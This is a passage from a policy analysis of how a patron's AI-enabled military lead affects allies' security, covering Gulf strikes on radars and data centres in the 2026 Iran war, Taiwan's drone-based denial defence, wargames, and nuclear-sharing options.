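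Suppose the adversary's warning system produces one serious false alarm every ten years. If its officers recognise such alarms as false 99 times in 100, the chance of a mistaken launch over the decade is 1 percent. If being rushed lowers their success rate to 97 in 100, the chance rises to 3 percent.

Horowitz also gives reasons to doubt that this will happen. Armed forces want systems that work, and leaders want to control their nuclear weapons themselves. Faster detection could give them more time to think. He says there is too little evidence so far for even a weak empirical claim. However, the first part of the mechanism doesn't require the adversary to have AI, since governments were dispersing missiles and planning to launch on warning long before modern AI.

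### Western Europe as a hostage

In the early Cold War, the Soviet Union could barely reach the United States, so it threatened America's allies instead. The Soviet army could overrun much of western Europe. By the mid-1960s the Soviet Union also had about 700 launchers for missiles that could hit western Europe but not the United States. In July 1961 Khrushchev told the British ambassador that six hydrogen bombs would be enough to destroy Britain and nine would be enough for France. Strategists described western Europe as a hostage for America's good behaviour.

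Khrushchev was especially angry about bases that helped the Americans find his missiles. The U-2 spy plane that the Soviet Union shot down in May 1960 had taken off from Pakistan and was heading for Norway. Khrushchev threatened to strike any base that such flights used, and Norway protested to Washington.

A hostage can restrain even a patron that is safe at home. The formula has so far assumed that the patron keeps V, the value of saving the ally, even if the war turns nuclear. If nuclear war would destroy the ally, the patron keeps V only when the war stays conventional, and it fights if

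(1 − p)V > C + pL

The patron's tolerable risk is then p* = (V − C)/(L + V). With V at 5, it falls only from 4 to 3.8 percent for a patron without a lead. It falls from 22.5 to 18 percent with a damage-limiting lead, and from the cap of 100 percent to 75 percent with a disarming lead.

If the patron had no AI lead, the ally's destruction would make up about 5 percent of the patron's loss in a nuclear war. With a disarming lead, that share would rise to 83 percent. An adversary that could no longer threaten Chicago would therefore have more reason to keep its remaining short-range weapons aimed at Seoul or Warsaw.

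### What the allies host

The locations of many of these targets are public. MiGFlug, a company that sells fighter-jet flights, names Greenland, Britain and Qatar on its blog as foreign hosts of America's largest early-warning radars. Governments and news organisations have described many other sites.

| Site | Host | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Pituffik | Greenland | Warns of missiles crossing the Arctic |
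| Fylingdales | Britain | Warns Britain and the United States of long-range missiles |
| Vardø | Norway | Tracks objects in space from close to Russia's northern submarine bases |
| Pine Gap | Australia | Receives data from satellites that detect missile launches |
| North West Cape | Australia | Sends messages to submerged submarines |
| Shariki and Kyogamisaki | Japan | Track North Korean missiles |
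| Seongju | South Korea | Tracks missiles for the American THAAD interceptors |
| Kürecik | Turkey | Tracks missiles from the Middle East for NATO |

Most of these sites give warning of an attack or help to stop one, so their hosts can honestly call them defensive. But a patron that had just destroyed most of an adversary's missiles would use the same radars to intercept the rest. An adversary that feared such a first strike would have good reason to target the radars.

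Russia appears to have practised an attack on Vardø. According to the head of Norway's military intelligence service, nine Russian aircraft flew towards it in attack formation in March 2017 and turned back before reaching Norwegian airspace. China put economic pressure on South Korea for accepting the THAAD battery, complaining that the battery's radar could see into China. It stopped group tours to South Korea and closed dozens of Chinese shops belonging to Lotte, the company that had supplied the land.

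### The 2026 war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Iran's missiles cannot reach American cities but can reach Arab countries across the Gulf that host American forces. The Congressional Research Service's *The Arab Gulf States, the Iran Conflict, and U.S. Relations* (2026), a briefing for American legislators, reports that Iran hit all six members of the Gulf Cooperation Council: Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. By 17 May it had fired more than 6,700 drones and missiles at them. Arab News' *GCC received 83% of Iran’s missiles and drones* reports that in the first month they received 83 percent of Iran's fire and Israel 17 percent.

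The conflict monitor ACLED thinks Iran was trying to deter American and Israeli action by increasing the harm to America's partners. Khrushchev reasoned in much the same way. None of the six had a treaty like NATO's, but Qatar had something close, because Trump had signed an order in September 2025 that would treat an armed attack on Qatar as a threat to American security.

Staying out of the attack on Iran gave allies little protection. Some Gulf governments had reportedly refused to let the United States use their airspace for the attack. Keir Starmer told Parliament that Britain had deliberately taken no part in the first strikes (*Prime Minister's Oral Statement on Iran*, 2026), but the UK Government (2026) had announced a day earlier that Iran was hitting British interests anyway. Iran targeted British bases in Cyprus, Bahrain and Qatar, according to the House of Commons Library's *Iran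 in 2026* (2026), even though Britain has its own nuclear weapons. The attacks also drew Britain further into the conflict, as it agreed to let American forces use its bases to destroy Iranian missiles.

The number of American troops in a country doesn't explain how often Iran attacked it. A July count in Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Attacks on Gulf States Surpass 7,000* lists 2,846 attacks on the UAE, 737 on Qatar, 700 on Bahrain and only 26 on Oman. The UAE hosted fewer American troops than Qatar or Bahrain, but it had close ties with Israel and an economy that depends on foreign business. Oman had been a mediator. On 7 March Iran's president apologised to his neighbours and promised to stop if no attacks came from their territory, but Khaleej Times' *Iranian attacks in the Gulf* (2026) still described a daily barrage several days later. Talks may have worked better after the April ceasefire.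 ACLED reports that attacks on the UAE then fell following its own negotiations with Iran.

### Radars and data centres

Iran targeted radars from the first days of the war. *US and allied radar sites in the Middle East struck* (Beaule, Charalambous and Inal, 2026) used satellite images and videos to identify at least ten radar sites that Iran or its allies had hit by mid-March. One was the early-warning radar in Qatar, which cost about $1.1 billion. Another was a THAAD battery's radar in Jordan, which Iran apparently destroyed, according to *Radar bases housing key US missile interceptor hit* (Bordeaux and Mezzofiore). The Space Review reports that satellite communication terminals at the US Navy's headquarters in Bahrain were also destroyed.

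The Institute for the Study of War (2026) judged on 11 March that, despite the damage, the share of ballistic missiles the defenders intercepted had not changed much. In the UAE, though, Beaule and colleagues found that the share of drones and missiles getting through rose from about 5 percent until 9 March to 25 percent on 10 March. But the higher figure covers a single day, and the UAE then stopped publishing complete figures.

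Iran also attacked commercial data centres. On 1 March its drones hit two of Amazon's in the UAE, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. Banking and other services failed. Iran confirmed it had targeted the data centres. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* cites an industry body that called this the first confirmed military attack on a cloud company of this size. In September Amazon still could not restore its Bahrain facility or one of its three UAE zones, according to Reuters' *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*.

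These were ordinary cloud centres. Those built for AI are usually much larger and cost at least $50 billion per gigawatt of capacity, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*. The UAE was planning a five-gigawatt complex and has since considered spreading the buildings out or putting them underground.

The war was still going on in November. PBS News' *Iran widens Gulf attacks by targeting U.S. air base in Kuwait* (2026) reports that Iran attacked an American radar installation in Bahrain on the 17th, the United States struck an Iranian missile site in reply, and Iran attacked Kuwait and Bahrain the next morning. Iran said its recent attacks were partly a response to American surveillance drones.

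### Would a nuclear power behave like Iran?

Iran had no nuclear force to protect, so the war can't show whether fear of AI would lead a government to disperse its warheads or delegate the power to use them. The war is better evidence about the choice of targets. Iran, which could not reach the patron, attacked the countries that hosted the patron's forces, and its first targets included radars as well as bases.

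Russia or China would have more to lose than Iran did by attacking radars in an allied country. The United States was already bombing Iran, whereas a Chinese missile strike on a Japanese radar might start the war that China feared. Japan also has a defense treaty with the United States, which the Gulf states did not. But a nuclear power that expected a disarming attack would have a stronger motive than Iran had to destroy the radars first, and better missiles to do it with.

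The Gulf's losses are a poor guide to what Japan or Poland might suffer. By 20 May the fighting had killed about 28 people in the six Gulf states, not counting Americans, because air defences stopped most of the drones and missiles. If defences stopped 19 of 20 nuclear missiles, the one that got through could kill tens of thousands.

The United States was far stronger than Iran and spent weeks bombing its missile forces, but Iran could still hit its neighbours almost nine months later. A patron that can protect its own cities may therefore still be unable to destroy every short-range weapon aimed at its ally.

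### Sabotage as a deterrent

A rival might attack an AI project before the project produced any military advantage. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any attempt. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. The sabotage could range from covert cyberattacks to missile strikes on data centres. They think sabotage would be fairly easy and that the threat of it already constrains the leading AI powers. To keep the arrangement stable, they want governments to make clear how they would escalate and to put data centres far from cities.

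If the threat worked, nobody would have to carry it out, and allies would be safer because no state would gain the lead that frightened its rivals. But the history is not very encouraging. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed attacking the Soviet Union before it became too strong, and that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack happened. Israel did destroy an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but Iraq could do little to retaliate.

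China might hesitate to bomb a data centre in Texas, even if it believed that the computers inside were about to make its missiles useless, because the United States could hit back very hard. A data centre abroad would be less dangerous to attack. The same might be true of the Dutch factory that assembles the most advanced chipmaking machines, or the South Korean plants that make most of the memory for AI processors. These factories give the United States a reason to defend the Netherlands and South Korea, but they also give China a reason to attack them. China would lose relatively little by stopping production of the Dutch machines, since it cannot buy them anyway.

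Iran's attack on Amazon's data centres supports the claim that such sites are easy to damage, at least when they are within a short drone flight of the attacker. It is weak evidence about whether a state would risk war to stop an AI project, because Iran was already at war and the data centres were running banking apps. The advice to build data centres far from cities is also hard for a small ally to follow. Bahrain covers less than 800 square kilometres, so nothing there is far from a city.

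### When a believable promise is frightening

People in allied countries may dislike a guarantee because they believe it. In a 2020 article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, Lauren Sukin reported a survey experiment in South Korea that varied how credible the American nuclear guarantee appeared. A more credible guarantee could raise support for a South Korean bomb, contrary to the usual assumption that people who trust their patron have less need of their own weapons.

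Sukin's explanation is that people who are convinced the United States would use nuclear weapons may also fear that it would use them too readily and that South Korea would suffer the consequences. A South Korean arsenal might seem to offer protection without leaving the decision to an American president. This fits the earlier example, in which a shield covering only the patron made it willing to run a 20 percent risk of nuclear war when the ally would accept only 15 percent.

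The experiment measured what members of the public said they would support, and their answers had no consequences for them. A government would also have to consider sanctions, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and China's reaction. Even if South Korea had its own bomb, the American radar at Seongju would still be a target. Still, the result is a warning to a patron that hopes an AI lead will calm its allies. If the lead convinces them only that the patron has become more willing to fight, some of them may feel less safe.

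### The ally's own sum

An ally can compare the attacks that a guarantee would prevent with those it would attract. Suppose that over ten years the guarantee cuts the chance of an invasion from 10 to 4 percent, but the adversary's fear of the patron's AI raises the chance of a nuclear strike on the ally from 1 to 3 percent. The guarantee then removes six percentage points of invasion risk and adds two of nuclear risk, so the ally is better off only if a nuclear strike would be less than three times as bad as an invasion.

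The table sets the loss from an invasion at 20, as in the earlier examples, and varies the loss from a nuclear strike.

| Nuclear strike | Loss from the strike | Expected loss without the guarantee | Expected loss with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One small warhead on a remote radar | 10 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| One warhead on a port | 40 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Several warheads on bases near towns | 60 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
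| Strikes on the largest cities | 100 | 3.0 | 3.8 |

An ally whose American facilities are in the desert might therefore accept a guarantee that an ally with a naval base in its second-largest city should refuse. People who live near a facility may judge the risk differently from their government. Norway, for example, could survive an attack on Vardø that killed all of the town's roughly 2,000 inhabitants.

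The answer also depends heavily on how likely a nuclear strike would be under the guarantee, which nobody can measure. If the guarantee raised the chance of a strike only to 2 percent, it would be worth having unless a strike was more than six times as bad as an invasion. If it raised the chance to 5 percent, it would be worth having only if a strike was less than one and a half times as bad. The false-alarm example shows how much a small change could matter, since mistaken launches rose from 1 to 3 percent when the officers missed two more false alarms in every hundred.

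Giving up the guarantee might not spare an ally the added risk, since an adversary may attack a former ally whose ports or airfields the patron might still use. The added risk also depends on the kind of lead. If the patron used AI to stop invasions and the adversary stayed confident that its nuclear weapons would survive, the chance of an invasion might fall to 4 percent while the chance of a nuclear strike stayed at 1 percent. The ally's expected loss would then fall from 3.0 to 1.8, even with the largest cities as targets.

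## Can AI-enabled conventional defence replace the nuclear promise?

Deterrence by denial is appealing because an ally that could stop an invasion on the beaches would have much less need to know what an American president would risk for it. The idea is old, but AI and cheap drones have persuaded some strategists that even a small country can now afford it. The 2026 National Defense Strategy promises a "strong denial defense" along the island chain that includes Japan and Taiwan.

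The most detailed plans are for Taiwan. It is an unusual ally, with no American defence treaty, but it is a good test because an invader would have to cross about 170 kilometres of water in ships that are hard to hide.

### The "hellscape" plan

In June 2024 Admiral Samuel Paparo, the commander of American forces in the Indo-Pacific, said he wanted to turn the Taiwan Strait into an "unmanned hellscape" to delay a Chinese fleet until other forces arrived. *Hellscape for Taiwan* (Pettyjohn and Campbell, 2026) argues that Taiwan should do this itself. Drones launched from distant American bases would need long ranges, which would make them expensive and therefore few. Taiwan could launch small ones from its own coast.

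The plan begins about 80 kilometres from shore, where long-range drones, explosive boats and underwater vehicles would damage ships and make them use up their defensive missiles. Closer in, sea mines would slow the landing craft and force them into narrow lanes, where more drones would attack them. Over the last 5 kilometres and on the beaches, soldiers would fly short-range drones at whatever they could see. Anti-ship missiles would add to the attacks at every stage.

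Radars, satellites and surveillance drones would have to find the fleet early. Software would then have to match weapons to ships, or fifty drones might chase one transport while others got through. AI would be most useful for this matching and for steering drones that had lost contact with their operators. American forces already use AI for part of this work. In the war with Iran, where they struck more than 13,000 targets, it helped them combine intelligence, rank targets and plan strikes, according to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026). But the Americans chose when to attack, whereas Taiwan's software would have to work just after China had attacked the island's satellites, networks and navigation signals.

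### What governments have bought

Taiwan's armed forces want more than 200,000 attack drones, 1,320 explosive boats and over 1,400 surveillance drones, according to The Straits Times' *Sea drone makers compete in Taiwan for soaring investment*. In August 2026 parliament passed a drone law worth about $7.5 billion over six years. Homeland Security News Wire's *Taiwan’s Parliament Finally Passes Drone Bill to Back Hedgehog Strategy* notes that the law only authorises the money, and that spending can't begin until parliament passes the 2027 budget. Parliament didn't pass the 2026 budget until mid-August of that year.

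Taiwan's present stock is far smaller, at about 5,000 drones in June according to SoylentNews. Shephard Media's *Taiwan welcomes first batch of Altius-600M drones* reported that some of the 291 Altius attack drones Taiwan ordered from the United States have arrived, and Janes reports that Taiwan took over the first two of four large surveillance drones in March. In June, Taiwan was still waiting for $29.72 billion worth of American arms of all kinds, according to O’Connor's *F-16s and MQ-9s Appear*.

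Manufacturing capacity may not be the main obstacle. Eurasia Review's *Taiwan To Acquire, Develop Drones To Strengthen Defense, Boost Exports* reports that Taiwan exported about 210,000 drones in the first seven months of 2026. That is roughly as many as its own forces want over six years. But the exported drones sold for about $1,100 on average, so most were probably too simple to attack a ship far from shore.

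The American Replicator programme was supposed to field thousands of drones in the Indo-Pacific by August 2025, but Taipei Times (2025) reported that it fell short, and officials told DefenseScoop (2025) that the armed forces had received hundreds. According to the transcript of a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing, *To Receive Testimony on the American Small Drone Industrial Base* (2026), the Pentagon was about to order 30,000 small attack drones in March 2026, and the committee's chairman expected 300,000 by 2027. These drones weigh less than 20 pounds and could help American troops already in Estonia, but they couldn't reach the Taiwan Strait from most bases in Japan.

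Governments on NATO's eastern flank have so far spent more on rockets, tanks and fortifications than on drones. Estonia received six American rocket launchers in 2025, and Poland has ordered hundreds from the United States and South Korea. Germany's parliament approved the country's first large order of attack drones in February 2026, partly for a German brigade in Lithuania. In 2025, NATO's military headquarters bought Maven, an American program that helps find and assign targets. The European Union planned to have the first parts of a border network of drone sensors and interceptors working by the end of 2026.

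South Korea is further ahead. It launched the last of five military reconnaissance satellites in November 2025, builds its own long-range missiles and planned to buy about 11,000 drones for training in 2026. Kessler, who studied Taiwan's drone industry for the newsletter ChinaTalk, thinks South Korea could arguably fight North Korea alone.

### What happened in Ukraine

Ukraine made several thousand small attack drones in 2022 and about 3 million in 2025. At the March hearing, Senator Jack Reed said drones now caused more than half of all battlefield casualties there. Drones have made it very hard for either army to advance, although Russia has gained ground slowly and with enormous losses.

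Ukraine has had similar success at sea. It had almost no navy, but in early 2024 its explosive boats sank several Russian ships, including a large landing ship, and Russia moved much of its fleet from Crimea to a safer port. This is encouraging for Taiwan, but the Ukrainians usually attacked one or two ships at a time, on nights they chose, while Taiwan might have to stop hundreds within a few days.

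Drones' main weakness in the Ukraine war has been jamming. *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence* (Scharre, 2024) found that people still flew most drones on both sides by remote control, so a drone that lost its radio link was useless. The Hudson Institute notes that Ukraine's small sea drones are usually remotely controlled too. RUSI estimated in 2023 that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month, largely because of Russian jamming. In early 2025, it estimated that 60 to 80 percent of Ukraine's small attack drones failed to reach their targets.

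Both armies in Ukraine now steer some drones through a fibre-optic cable, which can't be jammed but limits how far they can fly. Software that steers the drone on its final approach is a more promising answer to jamming at sea. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported in 2025 that it could raise the hit rate from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. But a tank in a field is easier to recognise than the right ship in a crowded, smoky strait. The war in Ukraine is therefore strong evidence that cheap drones are effective, but much weaker evidence that AI is.

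### Wargames of a Taiwan invasion

CSIS ran the best-known public wargame of an invasion, set in 2026. The Republic of Agora (2023), which reprints the CSIS report, explains that the game determined combat results by fixed rules, based on past battles and weapons data, rather than by an umpire's opinion. CSIS played the game 24 times, including three with the assumptions it thought most likely. Each turn covered three and a half days, and most games covered three or four weeks.

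China failed to conquer Taiwan in most of the CSIS wargames, but the United States typically lost two aircraft carriers and hundreds of aircraft. When Taiwan fought alone, China won. According to Vermilion China's *CSIS Wargame Analysis*, a successful defence depended on American use of Japanese air bases and rapid attacks on the Chinese amphibious fleet. American aircraft also used up their best anti-ship missiles within about a week, which is a good reason to have cheaper weapons as well.

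Later studies looked at drones directly. RAND analyst David Ochmanek told The War Zone that large swarms of cheap autonomous aircraft had proved decisive in RAND's modelling, some of it done with the US Air Force. Atlantic Council's *Aquatic Tiger* (2026) tested long-range underwater drones in a wargame and found them promising, but with technical and tactical limits. CNAS's *Swarms over the Strait* (2024) cites a companion report on the war in Ukraine, in which Pettyjohn found that drones had not yet revolutionised warfare. Modelling can be used to predict what a swarm would do if its software worked, but not whether the software would work under Chinese jamming.

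These games support the view that Taiwan and the United States could achieve denial together, but they offer little evidence that Taiwan could do it alone. Pettyjohn and Campbell accept that their plan still needs testing.

### Can numbers beat quality?

In their RAND report on AI and future warfare, Burdette and colleagues also considered whether AI favours a few excellent weapons or many ordinary ones. They used the Lanchester square law, a First World War-era formula in which a force's strength is the quality of each unit multiplied by the square of the number of units. In an example that ScienceBlog describes, 300 aircraft fight 950 cheap ones that are each one-ninth as effective. The smaller force has a strength of 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the larger has a strength of 950², or 902,500, so the larger force wins with about 300 aircraft left.

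AI can make fighter aircraft cheaper by replacing the pilot, who is expensive to train and whose seat and life support make an aircraft larger. The RAND researchers estimate that China's J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a simple robotic fighter would, so a robotic force three times as large could still be cheaper.

But the square law assumes that every aircraft can join the fight at once. If the 950 arrived in two equal waves, they would lose both battles, and about 200 of the superb aircraft would survive. An adversary that broke up a swarm by jamming would gain the same advantage. The value of numbers therefore depends on the communications or software that coordinate the swarm.

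### How many boats would it take?

Suppose China sends 400 transports, and the invasion will fail if it loses 160 of them. If each explosive boat has a 10 percent chance of disabling a transport, Taiwan needs about 1,600 boats, assuming none attacks a transport that is already disabled. If jamming cuts the chance to 2 percent, Taiwan needs about 8,000. Random targeting would send some boats at disabled transports, raising both numbers by about a quarter.

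| Success rate per boat | Boats needed, ignoring double hits | Boats needed if they choose targets at random |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 530 | 680 |
| 10% | 1,600 | 2,040 |
| 2% | 8,000 | 10,200 |

If each of the 1,320 boats in Taiwan's plan attacked a transport chosen at random, they would disable about 110 transports at a 10 percent success rate and about 25 at 2 percent. Missiles, mines and aerial drones would have to stop the rest.

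If each boat cost $250,000, about what Ukraine pays, 8,000 would cost $2 billion, roughly a quarter of the money in the drone law. Hiding them would be harder than paying for them, because each boat of Taiwan's design takes up a 40-foot shipping container and the island would be under missile attack. Better software might be a cheaper way to get the same result.

Even moderate losses on every crossing could ruin an invasion. Pettyjohn and Campbell cite an estimate that China's navy can land 19,000 troops in one trip, whereas the Allies landed about 156,000 in Normandy on the first day. If China lost 40 percent of its remaining ships on the way in on each crossing, it could never land more than 28,500 troops in total. If it lost only 8 percent, which is what 1,600 boats would achieve at a 2 percent success rate, it could eventually land more than 200,000. However, Taiwan would need new boats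 for each crossing, and China also plans to use civilian ferries.

### Why an ally might prefer denial

If the ally's own forces can stop an invasion, nobody has to guess V, because the government ordering them to fight is the one whose survival is at stake. That government also doesn't need a patron willing to use nuclear weapons first, a need Betts saw as the central weakness of a guarantee.

In an earlier example, the patron's guarantee was 60 percent credible without an AI lead. Suppose the ally could defeat an invasion alone four times in five, and the patron's intervention would always save it. The ally would then fall only if its own defence failed and the patron stayed away. The chance of that is 0.2 × 0.4, or 8 percent, so the ally could be 92 percent confident of surviving, close to the 95 percent that Healey thought Europeans needed.

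American drones with American crews would reassure an ally less than drones it controlled itself, because a president would still have to let the American ones fight. Using them would lower C, since he could lose a thousand drones without losing a pilot, but he might still fear a nuclear war. Denial works without a decision by the patron only if the ally controls the weapons.

Denial also has to be visible to deter an attack. A program that recognises ships is harder to show off than a missile, and revealing how it works would help an enemy fool it. Erica Lonergan similarly argues in her Perry World House essay that secrecy makes AI capabilities hard to signal. China might therefore attack because it underestimates a defence that would defeat it.

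Wes Hutto, who teaches strategy to American air force officers, raises a broader objection in a piece published by the Modern War Institute. He doubts that Taiwan's armed forces will give up the fighters and warships that make Taiwan look like a sovereign state, or that its divided public will accept a heavily militarised island. He also cites a survey in which Taiwanese people who lacked confidence in their armed forces were less willing to fight, especially if they didn't expect American troops to come. Planning to fight alone could therefore make people less willing to fight. The August drone law suggests that he is too pessimistic about Taiwan's willingness to change, but only slightly, because the law's funding is late and uncertain.

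### How an adversary could respond

An adversary whose invasion was failing might threaten to use nuclear weapons. In a later CSIS wargame, published in December 2024, players simulated a Chinese invasion of Taiwan 15 times. The Chinese teams felt most pressure to use nuclear weapons when their invasion was close to defeat, and three games ended in general nuclear war. In autumn 2022 American intelligence reportedly estimated up to a 50 percent chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if Ukraine trapped its army near Kherson. Russia withdrew its troops instead, so defeat doesn't always lead to escalation.

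Thousands of boats in scattered containers would be a poor target for an ordinary nuclear strike, but a nuclear explosion high above them could burn out unprotected electronics over a wide area. The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* describes a Washington workshop on how NATO should respond to a large AI-enabled drone attack in the Baltic region. Participants considered such a nuclear burst highly escalatory and politically unacceptable for NATO. An Estonian government would also want to know whether Russia considered it unacceptable, which the workshop could not establish.

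The adversary could also bombard the ally instead of invading. Ukraine's drones have slowed the Russian army, but Russia launched about 800 drones at Ukraine in one night in September 2025.

A blockade is probably a bigger danger for Taiwan, which imports nearly all its energy and stores less than two weeks' supply of natural gas. CSIS examined this in another wargame, played 26 times. The opening scenario in CSIS's *Report Launch* has Chinese coast guard and militia vessels boarding merchant ships. Taiwan could attack those vessels with explosive boats, but it would then be firing the first shots, and however many boats it had, it could not make tanker owners risk the voyage. Kessler cites a survey in which most American and Taiwanese experts doubted that Taiwan could resist a blockade for more than three months without substantial American help.

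Ukraine gives some hope, because it used drones and missiles to push back the Russian fleet and reopen its ports in 2023. But Turkey had closed the Black Sea to Russian naval reinforcements, and nobody could block China's reinforcements that way.

China has AI and drones too. CNA (2025) studied writings by Chinese military experts and found that China is developing autonomous drones and swarms that it might use in a landing or a blockade. The Chinese company DJI has roughly 70 percent of the world drone market. *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* (Singer and Graham, 2025) reports that Chinese troops are also learning to disguise vehicles from an enemy's AI and flood it with false data. The defender still has an advantage that software can't remove, because the invader's troops have to cross the water. Estonia has less of this advantage because it has a land border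 with Russia.

### Who can switch it off?

A defence that runs on the patron's satellites or AI models still depends on the patron's willingness to provide them. In September 2022 Ukrainian sea drones heading for the Russian fleet in Crimea lost contact because the satellite network Starlink didn't work there, and its owner, Elon Musk, refused a request to turn it on. Ukraine's brief loss of American intelligence in March 2025 showed a similar dependence. Taiwan does not have Starlink, and Kessler doubts that it could count on American satellite images if the United States stayed out of a war.

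An ally buys this defence in case its patron stays out of a war. A patron that stayed out could undo much of the benefit of denial by also withdrawing its software and satellite data. Suppose the ally's chance of winning alone then fell from 80 to 30 percent. With a 40 percent chance that the patron stays out, the chance of conquest would rise from 8 to 28 percent (0.7 × 0.4), and the ally's confidence would fall to 72 percent.

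An AI lead makes it harder for an ally to avoid depending on its patron, because the patron would own the best models. The ally could instead run a slightly worse model on its own computers, which would probably be good enough to recognise ships and steer a boat into them.

### What denial can replace

A conventional defence strong enough to stop an invasion can replace the patron's threat to respond to one by using nuclear weapons first. De Gaulle doubted that threat, and an ally that could hold its own territory would no longer need it. Taiwan is a long way from being able to do so, and the Baltic states are too small to do it without allied troops, but the goal is reasonable.

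AI-enabled conventional defence can't replace the threat to answer a nuclear attack. South Korea may already be able to defeat a North Korean invasion, but most South Koreans still want their own nuclear weapons. The threat to answer a nuclear attack, which is the part of the guarantee that would remain, is also the hardest to believe. In the earlier example of a nuclear strike on a South Korean port, even a damage-limiting lead did not make the president willing to retaliate. Better drones would not change his decision, because they don't change L.

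An ally with a good conventional defence would still be safer, because the adversary could no longer win easily and would have to take the much greater risk of using nuclear weapons. But if the ally gave up the nuclear guarantee in exchange, using nuclear weapons might look less risky to the adversary.

### How to tell if the programme is failing

Ukraine made about 8,000 small drones a day in 2025. If Taiwan used drones at that rate, the number it plans to buy over six years would last less than four weeks. A landing might be over by then, but a long war would not be, and China could bomb the factories making replacements.

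Software is harder to judge from outside. Responsible Statecraft, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the Pentagon struggled to find software that could command large numbers of different drones for Replicator. In Taiwan, the American company Shield AI used its program to fly three drones in a coordinated search, according to Dallas Innovates' *Shield AI Flies Taiwan Drone Swarm Without Human Pilots*. That was a useful start, but a defence against 400 transports would involve thousands of drones. An ally should ask how many have flown together over water while someone was seriously trying to jam them.

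An ally may not discover how much it depends on one supplier until a crisis. Focus Taiwan reports that Taiwan's state weapons institute is using the same Shield AI software to develop its own AI pilots. Reed also warned that China dominates the supply of drone motors and batteries, so a drone assembled in Taiwan or Ohio may still need Chinese parts. The ally could test its dependence on American systems beforehand by holding an exercise with every American satellite link and software service turned off.

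## What an ally can do about a doubtful guarantee

An ally that doubts its patron can ask for a bigger say in the patron's plans, host more foreign troops, share the patron's nuclear weapons, look for a second patron, or build its own nuclear weapons. The options later in this list make the ally less dependent on one president's decision, but they usually cost more and take longer.

### A bigger say in the patron's plans

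Consultation is the least demanding option, and South Korea has tried it recently. After the Washington Declaration of April 2023, the United States and South Korea set up the Nuclear Consultative Group, and an American missile submarine visited Busan. Lind and Press (2025) report in *US-South Korea Nuclear Sharing* that South Korean confidence then fell. In 2023, roughly half of South Koreans doubted that the United States would answer a North Korean nuclear attack in kind. In a later poll, only 39 percent believed that it would defend them with nuclear weapons. The two polls may not be strictly comparable, but neither is evidence that the new arrangements reassured people.

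Lind and Press think the summit addressed the wrong problem, since "lack of warmth was never the problem" between the two countries. Even if US officials had attended every meeting, the president would still have to decide whether to risk an attack on Los Angeles.

Consultation lets an ally object to a plan before a crisis begins, so it is more useful to an ally that thinks its patron might be reckless than to one that fears abandonment.

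### Troops that can affect the battle

Dan Reiter and Paul Poast argue in *The Truth About Tripwires* that an attacker can overrun a patron's small force abroad and take what it wants, leaving the patron to decide whether a war is worth fighting. Many people still expect the deaths of even a few soldiers to draw the patron into war. Ferdinand Foch, a French general, is said to have used this reasoning before the First World War, when he told a British general that France would need only one British soldier and that he would make sure the man died.

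Paul Musgrave and Steven Ward tested the public's part in this theory with survey experiments. They described to Americans an attack on a foreign country, and varied whether American troops stationed there had died. The deaths did little to raise support for going to war. People may react differently to real deaths, but the historical record is mixed. Pearl Harbor brought the United States into a world war, but American forces withdrew from Beirut within months of the 1983 bombing that killed 241 American servicemen there.

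An ally should therefore ask what foreign troops could do in the first week of a war. *The Coming Crisis of NATO Deterrence* (Foreign Affairs, 2026) reports that in May 2026 the United States announced it would withdraw about 5,000 troops from Germany, and cancelled a long-range missile battalion for Germany and a combat team of 4,000 to 5,000 soldiers bound for Poland. These cuts hardly matter if any American deaths would bring the United States into a war, because tens of thousands of American troops remain in Europe. But if deterrence depends on what the forces can do, the missile battalion may be the most serious loss, although it was the smallest of the three.

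An ally can also host troops from several countries. Germany is building up a brigade of about 5,000 in Lithuania, which is large enough to delay an invasion and does not depend on an American president's orders.

### Sharing the patron's bombs

Under NATO's nuclear sharing arrangement, the US president could release American bombs stored in Europe to allied crews during a war. Lind and Press propose the same for South Korea. The United States would store bombs in underground vaults at air bases there, and South Korean pilots would train to drop them. The two governments would agree in advance when the United States would hand the bombs over, perhaps after a major conventional attack or only after a nuclear one.

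They think sharing would be better than just returning American nuclear weapons to South Korea under American control, because under American control the president would still have to order the strike himself. With sharing, he would release a bomb and South Korea would decide whether to use it. North Korea might blame Washington anyway. But if sharing made North Korea only half as likely to retaliate against an American city, a president might release a bomb in some cases where he would not order a strike.

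The Non-Proliferation Treaty poses a legal difficulty because it forbids nuclear states to give nuclear weapons to others. Washington has argued that the treaty would no longer apply in a major war, since its purpose is to prevent one.

In June 2026 the Financial Times reported that the United States was open to placing aircraft able to carry nuclear bombs in more European countries. Poland and the Baltic states were interested, but an agreement was not imminent (Höller, 2026, *US may consider placing nukes in Poland, Baltic States, report says*). The talks might not change policy at all (Tastan Sevinc, 2026, *US weighs expanding nuclear-sharing arrangements in Europe*). One of the newspaper's sources said the talks were meant to show that the American nuclear guarantee would continue while Europeans took over more of the conventional defence.

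AP's *Poland and Lithuania confirm exploring a bigger role in nuclear deterrence* (2026) quotes officials from both countries confirming the discussions, though Poland denied planning to host nuclear weapons. Polish analyst Artur Kacprzyk suggested a compromise he called "nuclear sharing light". American bombs would stay further west, but Polish aircraft would be certified to carry them and could take over if Russia destroyed the German or Dutch aircraft.

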